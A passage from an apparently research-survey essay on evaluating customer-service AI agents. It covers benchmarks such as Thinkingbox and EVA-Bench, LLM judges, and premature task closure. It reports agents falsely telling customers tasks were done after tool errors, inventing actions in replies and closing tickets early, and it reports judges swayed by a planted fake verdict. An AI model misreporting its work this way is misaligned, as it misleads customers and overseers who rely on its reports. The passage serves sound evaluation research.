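The detector also performs worse in domains it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version back up to 0.83, but made the decision-tree version worse. The detector worked much better on new models, scoring about 0.9 on agents that weren't in its training data. A company could therefore probably keep its detector when it changes models, but would need to label new examples when it moves into a new domain.

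Rewording is another weakness. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they confidently reported success. A failed run that ends with a claim of success is a false success, so the detector should have flagged all 50. It changed its verdict to false success on only 10, which on this reading means it missed 40, or 80 percent. Advani instead presents the 10 changed verdicts as a sign that rewording can fool the detector in 20 percent of cases. Two LLM judges each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 rewritten runs.

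On AppWorld, a similar detector that looked at the sequence of calls reached 0.95. The data again contained only failures, so the detector only had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which the agents' own status already does.

### Judges that can check the records

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the text a judge normally reads doesn't include database records, so the judge has to look them up before it can confirm that anything happened. Several studies have tested how much these lookups help.

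Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk where a script handles every case correctly, then made copies of its runs with one fault in each. Many of the faults, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount, left the final reply unchanged. A small model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 faultless runs.

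The step-by-step judge did badly when the fault was in the reply. Mohammadi took 50 correct runs and added an invented statement to each reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge missed 41 of them because it checked each step but not whether the reply matched the steps. When Mohammadi let a model run the refund desk, a similar judge caught only 6 of the 13 runs that went wrong. The other 7 are the failures that matter most here. In each, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote something that read like a resolution, and the judge missed this even though it could see every step.

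Yang and colleagues got much better results by having the judge check one claim at a time. They collected 435 work reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Their detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, picks out each claim in a report and looks for evidence in the record of the agent's work. It caught 87 percent of the bad claims, while the same model, given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 60 percent and raised more false alarms.

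This contradicts Advani less directly than it may seem to, because the coding reports are a different kind of text and GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of Advani's judges. But both methods in the comparison used the same model and records, so the improvement must come from the judging procedure.

Letting the judge query the database gives more mixed results. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools and access to the state the agent had left behind. Averaged over all tasks, this raised F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by about 13 points for each of two models. On database tasks, which are the most similar to issuing a refund, the gains were only 1.8 and 6.4 points, to 67 and 73. The set had about as many successes as failures, so a judge that always answered "success" would have scored about 67.

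A judge can also find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false note stating that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Although the judges could inspect the results themselves, the note overturned up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by two Claude models, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The effect was about half as strong when the note appeared as one of the agent's own messages. An agent's confident closing message could plausibly have a similar effect, even on a judge that has looked at the database.

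When a program can check whether a task was completed, it is usually a better choice than an LLM judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, a program that read the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge agreed on 95.

A company can use such a program even without an answer key, because a claim is easier to check than a whole task. An evaluator can't decide whether the agent completed the lamp buyer's request without knowing everything she wanted, but a program can check the sentence "your $40 refund is on its way" just by looking for a $40 refund on her order. A language model could pick out the claim. Smyth and colleagues divided the work in roughly this way, with a program listing the unread files and an LLM judge deciding what the agent's report claimed. This check wouldn't detect that the agent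 had forgotten the new address, but it could catch an invented refund before the chat ends.

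## Thinkingbox, where agents stop with business tasks undone

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) listed everything that each of 507 tasks required, so their benchmark, Thinkingbox, can also detect steps that an agent forgets and never mentions.

The team, from Microsoft and four American universities, started from private companies' support cases and replaced the names and records with invented ones. The tasks are split almost evenly among an online shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The agent has tools, a written policy and a simulated user to talk to, as in τ-bench.

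In Thinkingbox the agent ends the conversation by adding a completion marker to its last message, so it can stop too soon, whereas in τ-bench the simulated user decides when to end. A Thinkingbox run also ends once the customer has replied ten times. In a sample of 15,000 conversations, 5,843 contained nothing from the customer after the opening request. Those customers had no chance to accept or object to the result, but the benchmark doesn't penalize the agent for that.

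### One wrong record fails the run

When a run ends, a program compares the database with the one final version that Li and colleagues consider correct. It looks for wrong values, missing records and extra ones. In 30 of the tasks, an LLM judge also checks something about the agent's final message, such as whether the agent kept a hotel's confidential classification to itself. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

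verdict = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

An agent that issues the right refund but also opens a duplicate support ticket therefore fails.

Refusals leave records too, which avoids a weakness of the original τ-bench. In one insurance task, a customer wants a copy of her ID card but can't supply the second piece of information needed to verify her identity. The agent has to refuse, open a ticket, and leave it pending until she provides the information, so an agent that did nothing would fail.

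In the other 477 tasks, the final message doesn't affect the grade. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right changes, misreport them to the customer and still pass. They also left out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, so the remaining tasks are probably more clear-cut than those a real help desk handles.

### An onboarding ticket that has to stay open

Billy Bishop, a new analyst at the consulting firm, has to take four courses. He was enrolled in two of them during an earlier conversation, and he now asks the agent to enrol him in the other two, on data privacy and anti-harassment. He says he hasn't finished any of the courses and asks whether he should get in touch again when he has, so that the agent can close his ticket.

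In one passing run that Li and colleagues publish, GPT-5.4 asks an employee for his email address, finds his record and open ticket, and looks up two courses. It enrols him in both and changes the ticket's status to "pending". It then tells him to reply on the same ticket when he has finished, and ends the conversation.

The ticket had to stay open because it tracks Bishop's training, which he has yet to do. Closing it would have been an easy mistake, because GPT-5.4 had already made both of the enrolments he wanted. If the agent had set the status to "solved", that one wrong value would have failed the run.

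An agent made this mistake in one of the retail tasks. A customer's $745 stand mixer was 15 days late and stuck at a distribution centre, and she demanded a full refund or a significant discount. The agent correctly worked out that she was entitled to neither under the policy, and opened a ticket. It asked whether it could help with anything else "in the meantime", then marked the ticket as solved before she could answer.

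The ticket should have stayed on hold until the carrier resolved the delay. This was premature completion because the problem was still open and the customer had no chance to object.

### Results over twenty attempts

Li and colleagues tested 18 models and gave each one 20 attempts at every task. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Success on one attempt | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Published pass^20 |
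|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 30.62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 10.93% |

The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the power of 20, so a task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36 to the total. They chose this method because the exact count can't distinguish between models that almost never pass a hard task 20 times. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals its exact count, 241 of 507 tasks, so it probably comes from that count rather than the estimate.

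GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate on one attempt, but GPT-6 Astra fails more consistently on the same tasks. It passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. It passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it can evidently do most of them, but a company couldn't predict which customers it would fail. A company using GPT-6 Astra could find the tasks it always fails and give those to people.

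Success also depended heavily on the type of business. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69 percent of its attempts at the retail tasks and 8 percent at the insurance ones. A company that chose it for its score on a retail benchmark could greatly overestimate how well it would do in another industry.

Eight of the models also scored between 90.7 and 95.2 percent on HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, compared with 19.3 to 66.5 percent on Thinkingbox. The HumanEval+ scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models well, but the comparison shows that an agent can be very good at producing correct answers and still leave most business tasks unfinished or wrong.

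Errors by the simulated user may have caused some of the failures, though probably not many. Two LLM judges flagged about 6 percent of its replies in the sample as containing unsupported or contradictory statements. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged replies and confirmed only about half.

### How the failed runs ended

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many looked finished. They applied three tests, each stricter than the last:

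- In 84.9 percent of the failures, the agent's last message contained the completion marker and no question.
- In 80.9 percent, the agent had also called at least one tool that changes records.
- In 67.2 percent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

By the strictest test, two thirds of the failures looked like completed work. The same 12 models had 41,827 successful runs. Even if all of those also looked finished, at least 56 percent of the runs that looked finished had failed.

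This figure can include runs where the agent ended cleanly but admitted that it couldn't do what the customer wanted, so it isn't a rate of false success. Not all the agents stopped too early, either. The database had a missing record or change in 25 percent of the failures, an extra one in 43 percent and a wrong value in 78 percent, and many runs were in more than one group. The 25 percent understates how often agents left something out, because if an agent forgets to put a ticket on hold, for example, the ticket still exists and the program reports a wrong value.

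Li and colleagues publish the full record of several failures, in which agents left work undone in different ways. In one, a customer asked about a ticket for a package that the carrier had marked as delivered but that never arrived. The agent found the ticket and described it accurately but changed nothing, and the customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it." The run failed because the shop's policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated.

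Whether this task failed is debatable. The customer wanted information and got it, and the missing step was part of the company's procedure. Her thanks don't prove that the task succeeded, because the simulated user is instructed to use those exact words when a reply meets its need.

Another agent reported success after an error. Daniel Wright, a newly promoted employee at the bank, had read-only access to an administration panel and needed permission to make changes. When the agent tried to grant it, the tool returned an error because he already had access to the application. The agent told him it had updated his access, then ended the conversation. This was both premature termination and false success, because the agent should have removed his old access, granted the new level and recorded the change in a ticket.

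Li and colleagues also sorted each failure into one of four categories. On average across 14 models, 79.9 percent were errors in using tools, 10.3 percent were wrong changes, 7.0 percent were incomplete resolutions for the user and 2.9 percent were runs in which the agent omitted a required change. Early stopping looks rare in the last two figures partly because of the order of the sorting rules. A run with a tool error that the agent didn't recover from always goes into the first category, whatever else went wrong. Wright's missing access and missing ticket therefore count as a tool error.

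### Premature termination in other studies

Other researchers have treated stopping early as a separate category. The best-known list is MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of cooperating agents (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). It sorts 1,642 records of agents' work into 14 types of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown by MAST type in which premature termination accounts for 6.2 percent. Being unaware of stopping conditions accounts for 12.4 percent, but that type can include agents that continue too long.

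The 6.2 percent is much lower than Thinkingbox's 67 percent because MAST sorts failures by what went wrong, while Li and colleagues counted how many failures looked finished at the end, whatever the cause. Such frequencies are also rough when an LLM labels the failures. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, the best model without extra structure labeled only 18 percent of them correctly.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 kinds of problem that agents run into, including "stopping too early". They note that this problem can start in the agent's plan or in how the agent carries it out. The remedy depends on where it starts. An agent whose plan never included updating the ticket needs a better account of the task, while one that planned to update it and forgot might only need a reminder.

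An agent can also stop early while accurately reporting what it has done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that was supposed to form a hypothesis and test it. After about 65 seconds, it reported that it had completed the first stage, wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and stopped. It had written no code for the experiment and scored 0. A method that looks for false claims would miss this failure because the agent's report was true.

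When several agents work together, the lead agent may finish before the others have answered. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents for different people or organizations had to cooperate. They call this error "filing with a request outstanding" and found that it became more common as teams grew. The error is hard to avoid partly because the lead agent can't tell whether another agent is still working or the conversation is stuck, and if it waits for everyone, it may never finish.

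They also found lead agents writing in the final document that a file was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. This would mislead a reader into thinking the file was unavailable, even though it looks like an honest admission of a gap.

### Reaching the goal without stopping

An agent that is too reluctant to finish makes the opposite mistake, missing termination. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured both mistakes with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The agent sees through a camera, and its tasks include finding an object, turning on a lamp and reporting whether something is open. It isn't told whether its actions worked. It must end each task with a report, such as "success" or "open", before it runs out of steps.

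A program then records whether the agent reached the goal, and whether it both reached the goal and reported it correctly.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Reached the goal and reported it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao was more than twice as likely to both reach it and report it. InternVL reached the goal in 399 tasks but filed no report in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around the house after the work was done.

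An agent with a small gap between the columns can still often declare unfinished tasks complete. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, has a gap of only 4.1 points, but it falsely reported success in 69.9 percent of all tasks. It reported success so readily that it seldom failed to report a task it had completed. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65 and 88 percent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

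Chen and colleagues then added a signal after each action to show the agent if an object was too far away to reach or if something blocked the agent's path. The signals didn't show whether the agent had reached its goal. Four of the ten models improved by 12 to 13 points on reaching the goal and reporting it correctly, and the other six improved by 3 points or less.

Claude Sonnet 4, one of those six, made 23 points fewer false reports, but its share of tasks with no report rose by 8.5 points and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9. It also took 10.8 steps per task instead of 6.8. Discouraging an agent from stopping too soon can therefore make it work longer without finishing more tasks. In customer service, the extra steps would add expense and keep the customer waiting longer.

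### Checks before the agent closes a task

To keep agents from stopping early, *SHIELDA* recommends explicit completion criteria and checks on the state of the work. Thinkingbox already has one such criterion. Its instructions allow the completion marker only in a final answer or a polite closing message, and never in a message that asks a question. The agent in the mixer task broke this rule by adding the marker after "In the meantime?" But most of the failed runs obeyed the ban on questions. The rule didn't prevent those failures because it concerns the wording of the last message. A criterion about the records would be more useful, such as "don't mark a ticket as solved while the delivery is unresolved". The ticketing software could enforce it without relying on the agent to remember it.

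A completion gate makes the agent check its work before it can stop. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes several versions, worded mainly for coding agents. When the agent tries to finish, one version tells it to reread its changes and look for mistakes or missed requirements. A stricter version tells it to run what it has changed and read the actual output. If it can't, it has to describe the work as "unverified". The stricter message also warns that rereading the code and finding nothing wrong is not evidence.

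For a customer-service agent, the equivalent would be to look up the record again before telling the customer the task is done. This would probably have helped with Wright's request, since his record still showed read-only access. It wouldn't have helped with the mixer, because the agent wrongly thought the ticket should be marked "solved" and would have found it marked that way.

An agent can also misread what it finds. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a user wants to turn off automatic replies to email. The agent calls the right tool on the right account, gets no error, and quotes the returned value and the time of the update as proof of success. But it had stored text where the software expected true or false, and the software treats any text as true, so the replies stayed on. Sending a test email would have revealed the problem, but reading the value again wouldn't have unless the agent knew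 how the software interpreted it.

There is still little direct evidence on how much a second look at the record helps in customer service. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both fairly old models. Without gates, the agents made what the paper calls premature commitments in 60 of 540 runs, 58 of them in the 300 airline runs and 2 in retail. The gates did not behave as expected when turned on. LLM judges about as capable as GPT-4.1 passed 9 to 11 of the 11 premature commitments that people had confirmed.

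A strict gate can stop more good work than bad. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), one gate required agents to include a progress marker in their messages and ended the run if the marker was missing. It ended 22.7 percent of runs for this reason, typically while the agent was asking for clarification, compared with 1.6 percent for claiming completion too soon. Only 235 of the 576 runs under this gate succeeded, though all 235 ended with an accurate report. Sending the agent back to add the marker would presumably waste less work than ending the conversation.

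Of the remedies in Thinkingbox, training has the clearest measured benefit. Li and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on separate tasks and rewarded them only when a run passed every check.

| Model | Success before training | Success after training | Graphics processors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 60.8% | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 53.2% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 13.3% | 16 |

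After the training, Qwen3.8-27B scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on single attempts. Li and colleagues published only single-attempt scores for the trained models, so it isn't clear whether the models became more consistent or closed fewer tasks too early. In most tasks, the reward, like the benchmark, doesn't check what the agent tells the customer.

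## EVA-Bench and the problem of who ends the conversation

In τ-bench, the simulated customer decides when to end the conversation, which can help stop an agent from closing a task too early. But the customer can also leave too soon, and the agent then fails a task it never had the chance to finish. EVA-Bench, a test of voice agents from May 2026, has unusually detailed rules about when a call is over and who is to blame if it ends early. Older research on how people talk helps explain why such rules are necessary.

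### How people accept and close

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" for the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one real exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On this account, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

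Clark and Brennan argue that speakers normally look for positive evidence that they have been understood, because people who only watched for signs of trouble would end up believing many things without good reason. The evidence can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn such as an answer to the question, or continued attention. People want stronger evidence when details matter. In a study of British directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time.

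Acceptance in this sense shows only understanding, and accepting the result of a task requires more than understanding it. A customer who says "uh huh" while an agent explains that her refund will take three weeks has understood, but may be about to complain.

Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, used recordings of natural conversations to study how people stop talking. Whenever one speaker finishes a turn, it becomes someone else's turn, so turn-taking by itself would keep a conversation going forever. Falling silent doesn't end it, because the other person notices the silence and may take it for anger or brusqueness. The two speakers have to reach a point together where neither is expected to say more, and they usually finish by exchanging goodbyes.

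Before saying goodbye, speakers check that nothing is left to discuss. One says "OK" or "well" without adding anything, which gives the other a chance to raise a new subject or also pass. In customer service, "Is there anything else I can help with?" does the same. An agent that reports a refund and closes the chat in the same message skips both the check and the goodbye.

### How EVA-Bench tests a voice agent

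*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a study for the software company ServiceNow, tests 12 voice agents. Each agent attempts 213 scenarios five times, with a simulated caller who speaks to it aloud. The scenarios are 50 calls to an airline, 83 to a healthcare employer's human resources department and 80 to an IT help desk. Seven of the agents are "cascades", which turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and turn its reply into speech. Three are speech-to-speech models that work on the audio directly, and two are hybrids.

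The caller has a goal, a personality and a decision tree, which might include a rule to accept an earlier flight if the extra cost is under $200. These instructions are meant to leave only one correct outcome. A task counts as complete only if a hash of the final database (a short code that changes if any of the data changes) matches the hash of the correct version.

To pass on accuracy, the agent must complete the task, keep to the facts and the policy, and pronounce details such as codes and amounts correctly. AI judges assess the last two requirements. The table shows four of the agents.

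| Agent | Completed the task | Passed all accuracy tests | Estimated chance of passing them five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 73.9% | 46.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (cascade) | 73.6% | 49.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (cascade) | 60.9% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini (speech-to-speech) | 34.5% | 16.3% | 5.9% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 failed another accuracy test in more than a third of the calls where it completed the task. These calls resemble the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found in τ-bench. GPT-5.4 completed far fewer tasks than Gemini-3-Flash but matched its overall accuracy because it kept to the facts and the policy more often.

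Bogavelli and colleagues also scored the caller's experience, which depends on the agent's timing, brevity and progress. No agent passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience. GPT-5.4 passed on experience in under 1 percent of its calls, mainly because of poor timing.

Mishearing probably caused many of the failures. Cascades that correctly transcribed fewer than 70 percent of key details, such as names and confirmation codes, completed 37 percent of their tasks, compared with 60 percent for the other cascades. When the caller had a French accent and was phoning from a noisy coffee shop, the cascades' completion rate fell by 19 points on average. The speech-to-speech models stayed within 5 points of their usual rate.

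### Waiting for the outcome

The simulated caller has to hang up. Bogavelli and colleagues instruct it to wait until the agent has reported the actual outcome, such as a confirmation code or a booking reference. A statement of intent like "I'll book that now" isn't enough. If the caller can't tell whether the agent has finished, it has to ask.

The caller also mustn't hang up in the same turn in which it gives the agent information or approval. Approval includes:

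- agreeing to a transfer to a human agent
- choosing an option, such as a particular flight
- asking the agent to correct something
- confirming a summary that the agent still has to act on

In each case the agent still has to act, and the caller can't yet know how it will turn out. "Yes, go ahead" authorises a booking, whereas "Great, thanks" accepts one if it comes after the booking reference. A caller could say "yes" for either purpose, so an evaluator has to check what the agent had just said.

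The caller may give up if the agent reports an error in processing the request, makes no progress for five turns, or says goodbye. An agent can therefore still end a call early by saying goodbye before it has finished the task.

The caller must say no and hang up whenever the agent asks whether it can help with anything else. This instruction keeps the outcome predictable but makes the calls less realistic, because the question might remind a real caller of a request they had forgotten.

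### Calls that the caller ended too soon

Simulated callers don't always follow these instructions. Before scoring a call, Bogavelli and colleagues have GPT-5.2 read the transcript, the agent's tool calls and the caller's instructions, and decide whether the caller spoiled the test. If so, they discard the call and run it again.

In a check of four agents, EVA-Bench had to rerun 12 percent of calls, almost always because of the caller's behaviour. GPT-5.2 flagged 714 calls for such behaviour. The caller hung up too soon in 456 of them (63.9 percent), departed from its decision tree in 378 and withheld information in 204, with many calls in more than one group. If those proportions hold for the reruns, callers hung up too soon in 7 or 8 percent of all calls. Without the reruns, most of these calls would have counted as failures by the agent.

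GPT-5.2 has to judge the caller by what the caller could hear. If the agent says it has submitted a request but never calls the tool, a caller who then says goodbye has no way of knowing that the change is missing from the database. Staying on the line wouldn't help. The call stays in the results and the agent fails, so the caller's leaving doesn't excuse the agent's false claim of success.

The agent is also at fault if it demands something outside the scenario or puts off its own last step, such as marking an incident as resolved, until after the goodbyes. The caller is at fault if it hangs up while the agent is making normal progress, or if it agrees to a transfer and says goodbye at the same time.

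One debatable rule lets the caller hang up after the agent reports a technical error and offers to try again, in which case the agent fails without a second chance. Real callers do this too, but the rule makes the completion rate depend partly on the caller's patience.

Rerunning calls may also hide a weakness in some agents. If an agent's vague updates lead callers to think it has finished, GPT-5.2 might attribute the mistake to the callers, and the rerun would then remove the evidence.

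### A procedure for finding unacknowledged closure

An evaluator can apply the same distinctions to any transcript that comes with a record of the agent's tool calls:

1. Find each completion claim. "Your refund is on its way" is a claim, while "I'll refund that now" is only a promise.
2. Find the tool result that supports the claim. It has to come before the claim, and details such as the amount have to match.
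3. Classify the customer's next turn as acceptance, permission, objection, new request or silence.
4. Record who ended the exchange, and whether the customer could still have replied.

Suppose the lamp buyer's conversation goes like this:

1. She asks for a refund on the lamp and gives a new address for the rug.
2. The agent offers to refund $40 to her card and change the address.
3. She writes, "Yes, go ahead."
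4. The refund tool returns a reference number. The address tool returns an error because the warehouse has locked the order.
5. The agent tells her that her $40 refund is on its way and that the rug will go to her new address.
6. She writes, "Great. When will the rug arrive?"
7. The agent replies that it will arrive on Thursday at 14 Mill Road, which is her old address. It marks the ticket as solved and closes the chat.

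Her "yes" in step 3 is permission, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The agent makes its first completion claims in step 5. Marking the ticket as solved is also a completion claim.

| Completion claim | Supporting tool result | Customer's next turn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $40 refund is on its way | A $40 refund with a reference number | Acceptance and a new request | Completed and acknowledged |
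| The rug will go to the new address | None, because the tool returned an error | Acceptance and a new request | False success |
| The ticket is solved | None for the address | Silence, because the agent closed the chat | False success and unacknowledged closure |

The customer accepted the false claim in step 6 because she had no reason to doubt it. Step 7 gave her a reason, and she would probably have objected to the old address if the agent had not ended the chat at that point.

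If she had left straight after "Yes, go ahead", there would have been no claim of completion for her to accept. An evaluator using a simulated customer should rerun that conversation. With a real customer, it is better to record that she left early and check separately whether the agent did the work.

The third step is the hardest to automate. "OK" can mean "I accept that", "please do it" or just "I'm listening". A new request without a "great" before it is ambiguous too. It shows that the customer heard the result and chose to move on, which is stronger evidence than silence but weaker than her saying she is happy with it.

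### Other rules for ending a conversation

Contact centres already score conversations with yes-or-no questions. Human reviewers typically check under 5 percent of calls, and some companies now use language models to check more, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). The paper's example questions concern the agent's conduct, such as whether it greeted the customer. To require the customer's acknowledgement, a contact centre would need a question about the customer, such as "Did the customer accept the resolution after hearing the result?"

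A language model might not answer that question consistently. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the agent's name or politeness. The yes-or-no answer changed in 5.4 to 13.0 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

Companies that test voice agents may also score how a call ends. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial testing platforms on six measures, including "appropriate call closure" and "expected outcome achievement". Scoring these two separately is sensible because an agent can say goodbye properly without having done anything. A closure test that checks only for closing words would pass the lamp buyer's agent if it had said goodbye. Across the six measures, the platforms matched human judgements 62.7, 75.7 and 86.7 percent of the time. Three of the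 five researchers work for Evalion, the platform that came first, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Researchers who use τ²-bench and similar tests have mostly tried to fix the simulated customer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) includes a retail conversation with the same fault as Sophia Taylor's airline booking, in which the customer approved a change and sent the stop signal in one message. Several groups have changed the rules to prevent this:

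- In *τ^τ-Bench*, the simulated customer may stop only after the agent has confirmed every action, and its instructions state that giving consent is not completion. If it only wants information, it can stop when it has the information.
- Shim and colleagues remove the stop signal from a message such as "Yes, please go ahead" and let the conversation continue.
- For the language model described in *GLM-5* (2026), the developers changed the customer's instructions in the retail and telecom tasks because customers were leaving too soon. In telecom, for example, the customer can't signal a transfer until the agent has announced it. This seems fair, but it makes GLM-5's scores harder to compare with those of models tested under the original instructions.

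*DischargeBench* (2026), which tests agents that explain aftercare to patients leaving hospital, uses a third model to decide when the session is complete. That decision has no effect until the conversation has reached ten turns. The minimum prevents very early endings, but a patient can still be confused after ten turns. *VitaBench* (2025), a set of food-delivery, shopping and travel tasks, leaves the decision to the agent, as Thinkingbox does.

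A simulated customer can also fail to stop, which *ARGUS* (2026) treats as a separate error from stopping early. A customer that writes "Thanks" or "Bye" but omits the stop signal has made a formatting mistake, while one that leaves too soon has failed to pursue its goal. The formatting mistake can still affect the score, because the agent has to keep talking after the customer has accepted the result and might make an unnecessary change.

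The revised rules for simulated customers ensure that the agent reports the result before the customer leaves. This gives the customer a chance to object, but the customer may not take it.

### Simulated users who settle for too little

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks from the τ-bench family, and had seven models play the customer. Depending on the customer, GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent overall and from 58.8 to 88.6 percent on the retail tasks. Each customer did each task only once, so chance accounts for some of the spread, but a gap of 30 points over the 114 retail tasks is too large to be mostly luck.

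Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each customer had followed its instructions. Jain and Sandhu classed early stopping as "goal deviation", along with giving up on the goal and accepting a forbidden or inadequate outcome.

| Fault by the simulated user | Failures found | Average change in the agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal deviation | 134 | −51.5 points |
| Giving information before the agent asks for it | 480 | −4.3 points |

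Goal deviation is fairly rare, but when it happens the agent usually fails. Jain and Sandhu don't report the effect of early stopping separately. Some of the 51.5 points may also come from reverse causation, because a customer is more likely to give up or settle for less when the agent is already doing badly.

The customer's mistakes don't always lower the agent's score. In 24.4 percent of GPT-5.5's successful runs, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions. One telecom customer said that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed. An evaluator who relied on the customer's acceptance would have counted that as a good sign.

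LLM judges don't catch all of these faults. For the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu also used a program to check whether customers had made the required changes to their phones. Customers missed a change in 54 of 658 runs, and the judge found nothing wrong in 23 of those. This is a reason to doubt Bogavelli and colleagues' statement that failures in EVA-Bench are "unambiguously attributable to agent error". GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on the examples they used to validate it, but it could still miss some spoiled calls.

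A better simulated user doesn't have to cost much. Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5 percent of runs and cost less than 2 cents per conversation. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best of the seven, did so in 86.4 percent of runs but cost about three times as much.

### Whether a finished task needs an acknowledgement

An evaluator could go further and count a task as finished only once the customer has accepted the result. One objection is that this wastes time. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the work both sides put into a conversation, and every extra turn adds to it. Someone who has just asked about opening hours, for example, doesn't want to be asked whether the answer was satisfactory.

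But Clark and Brennan also argue that people need only enough evidence for their current purposes. A shop could require acceptance for refunds and address changes but not for opening hours. An extra ten-second exchange would add only about 4 percent to a call of four or five minutes, the average length in EVA-Bench. Often no extra exchange would be needed, because many customers say "great, thanks" without prompting.

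A more serious objection is that people say thank you when their problem hasn't been solved. They may just be polite, or they may not know yet that something went wrong, like the callers in the 1998 TOOT experiment who wrote down the wrong train. If developers rewarded an agent for acknowledgements, it could also learn to press customers for them.

For these reasons an acknowledgement can't replace a state check, but it can indicate whether the customer wanted this result, which the database doesn't record. It is more useful when the agent gives her details to check. She can spot a mistake more easily in "I've refunded $40 to the card ending in 1182" than in "You're all set." Bogavelli and colleagues build this into their test by telling the caller to correct an agent that repeats the wrong amount.

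The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that many satisfied customers simply leave.

A strict rule would count every conversation where the customer goes silent as a failure, while some commercial products count it as a success. Neither is justified, because silence doesn't show what the customer thought.

An evaluator can instead report the silent customers separately. Suppose the shop's agent makes the right changes in 100 conversations, and 50 customers accept the result, 10 object and 40 leave without responding. The acceptance rate is 50 percent if silence counts as rejection and 90 percent if it counts as acceptance. It is 83 percent (50 out of 60) if the evaluator leaves out the silent customers, which assumes they would have accepted at the same rate as those who replied. Publishing all three counts avoids choosing among these assumptions, and asking a sample of the 40 whether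 they got what they wanted would narrow the range.

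## When 451 people replaced the simulated customer

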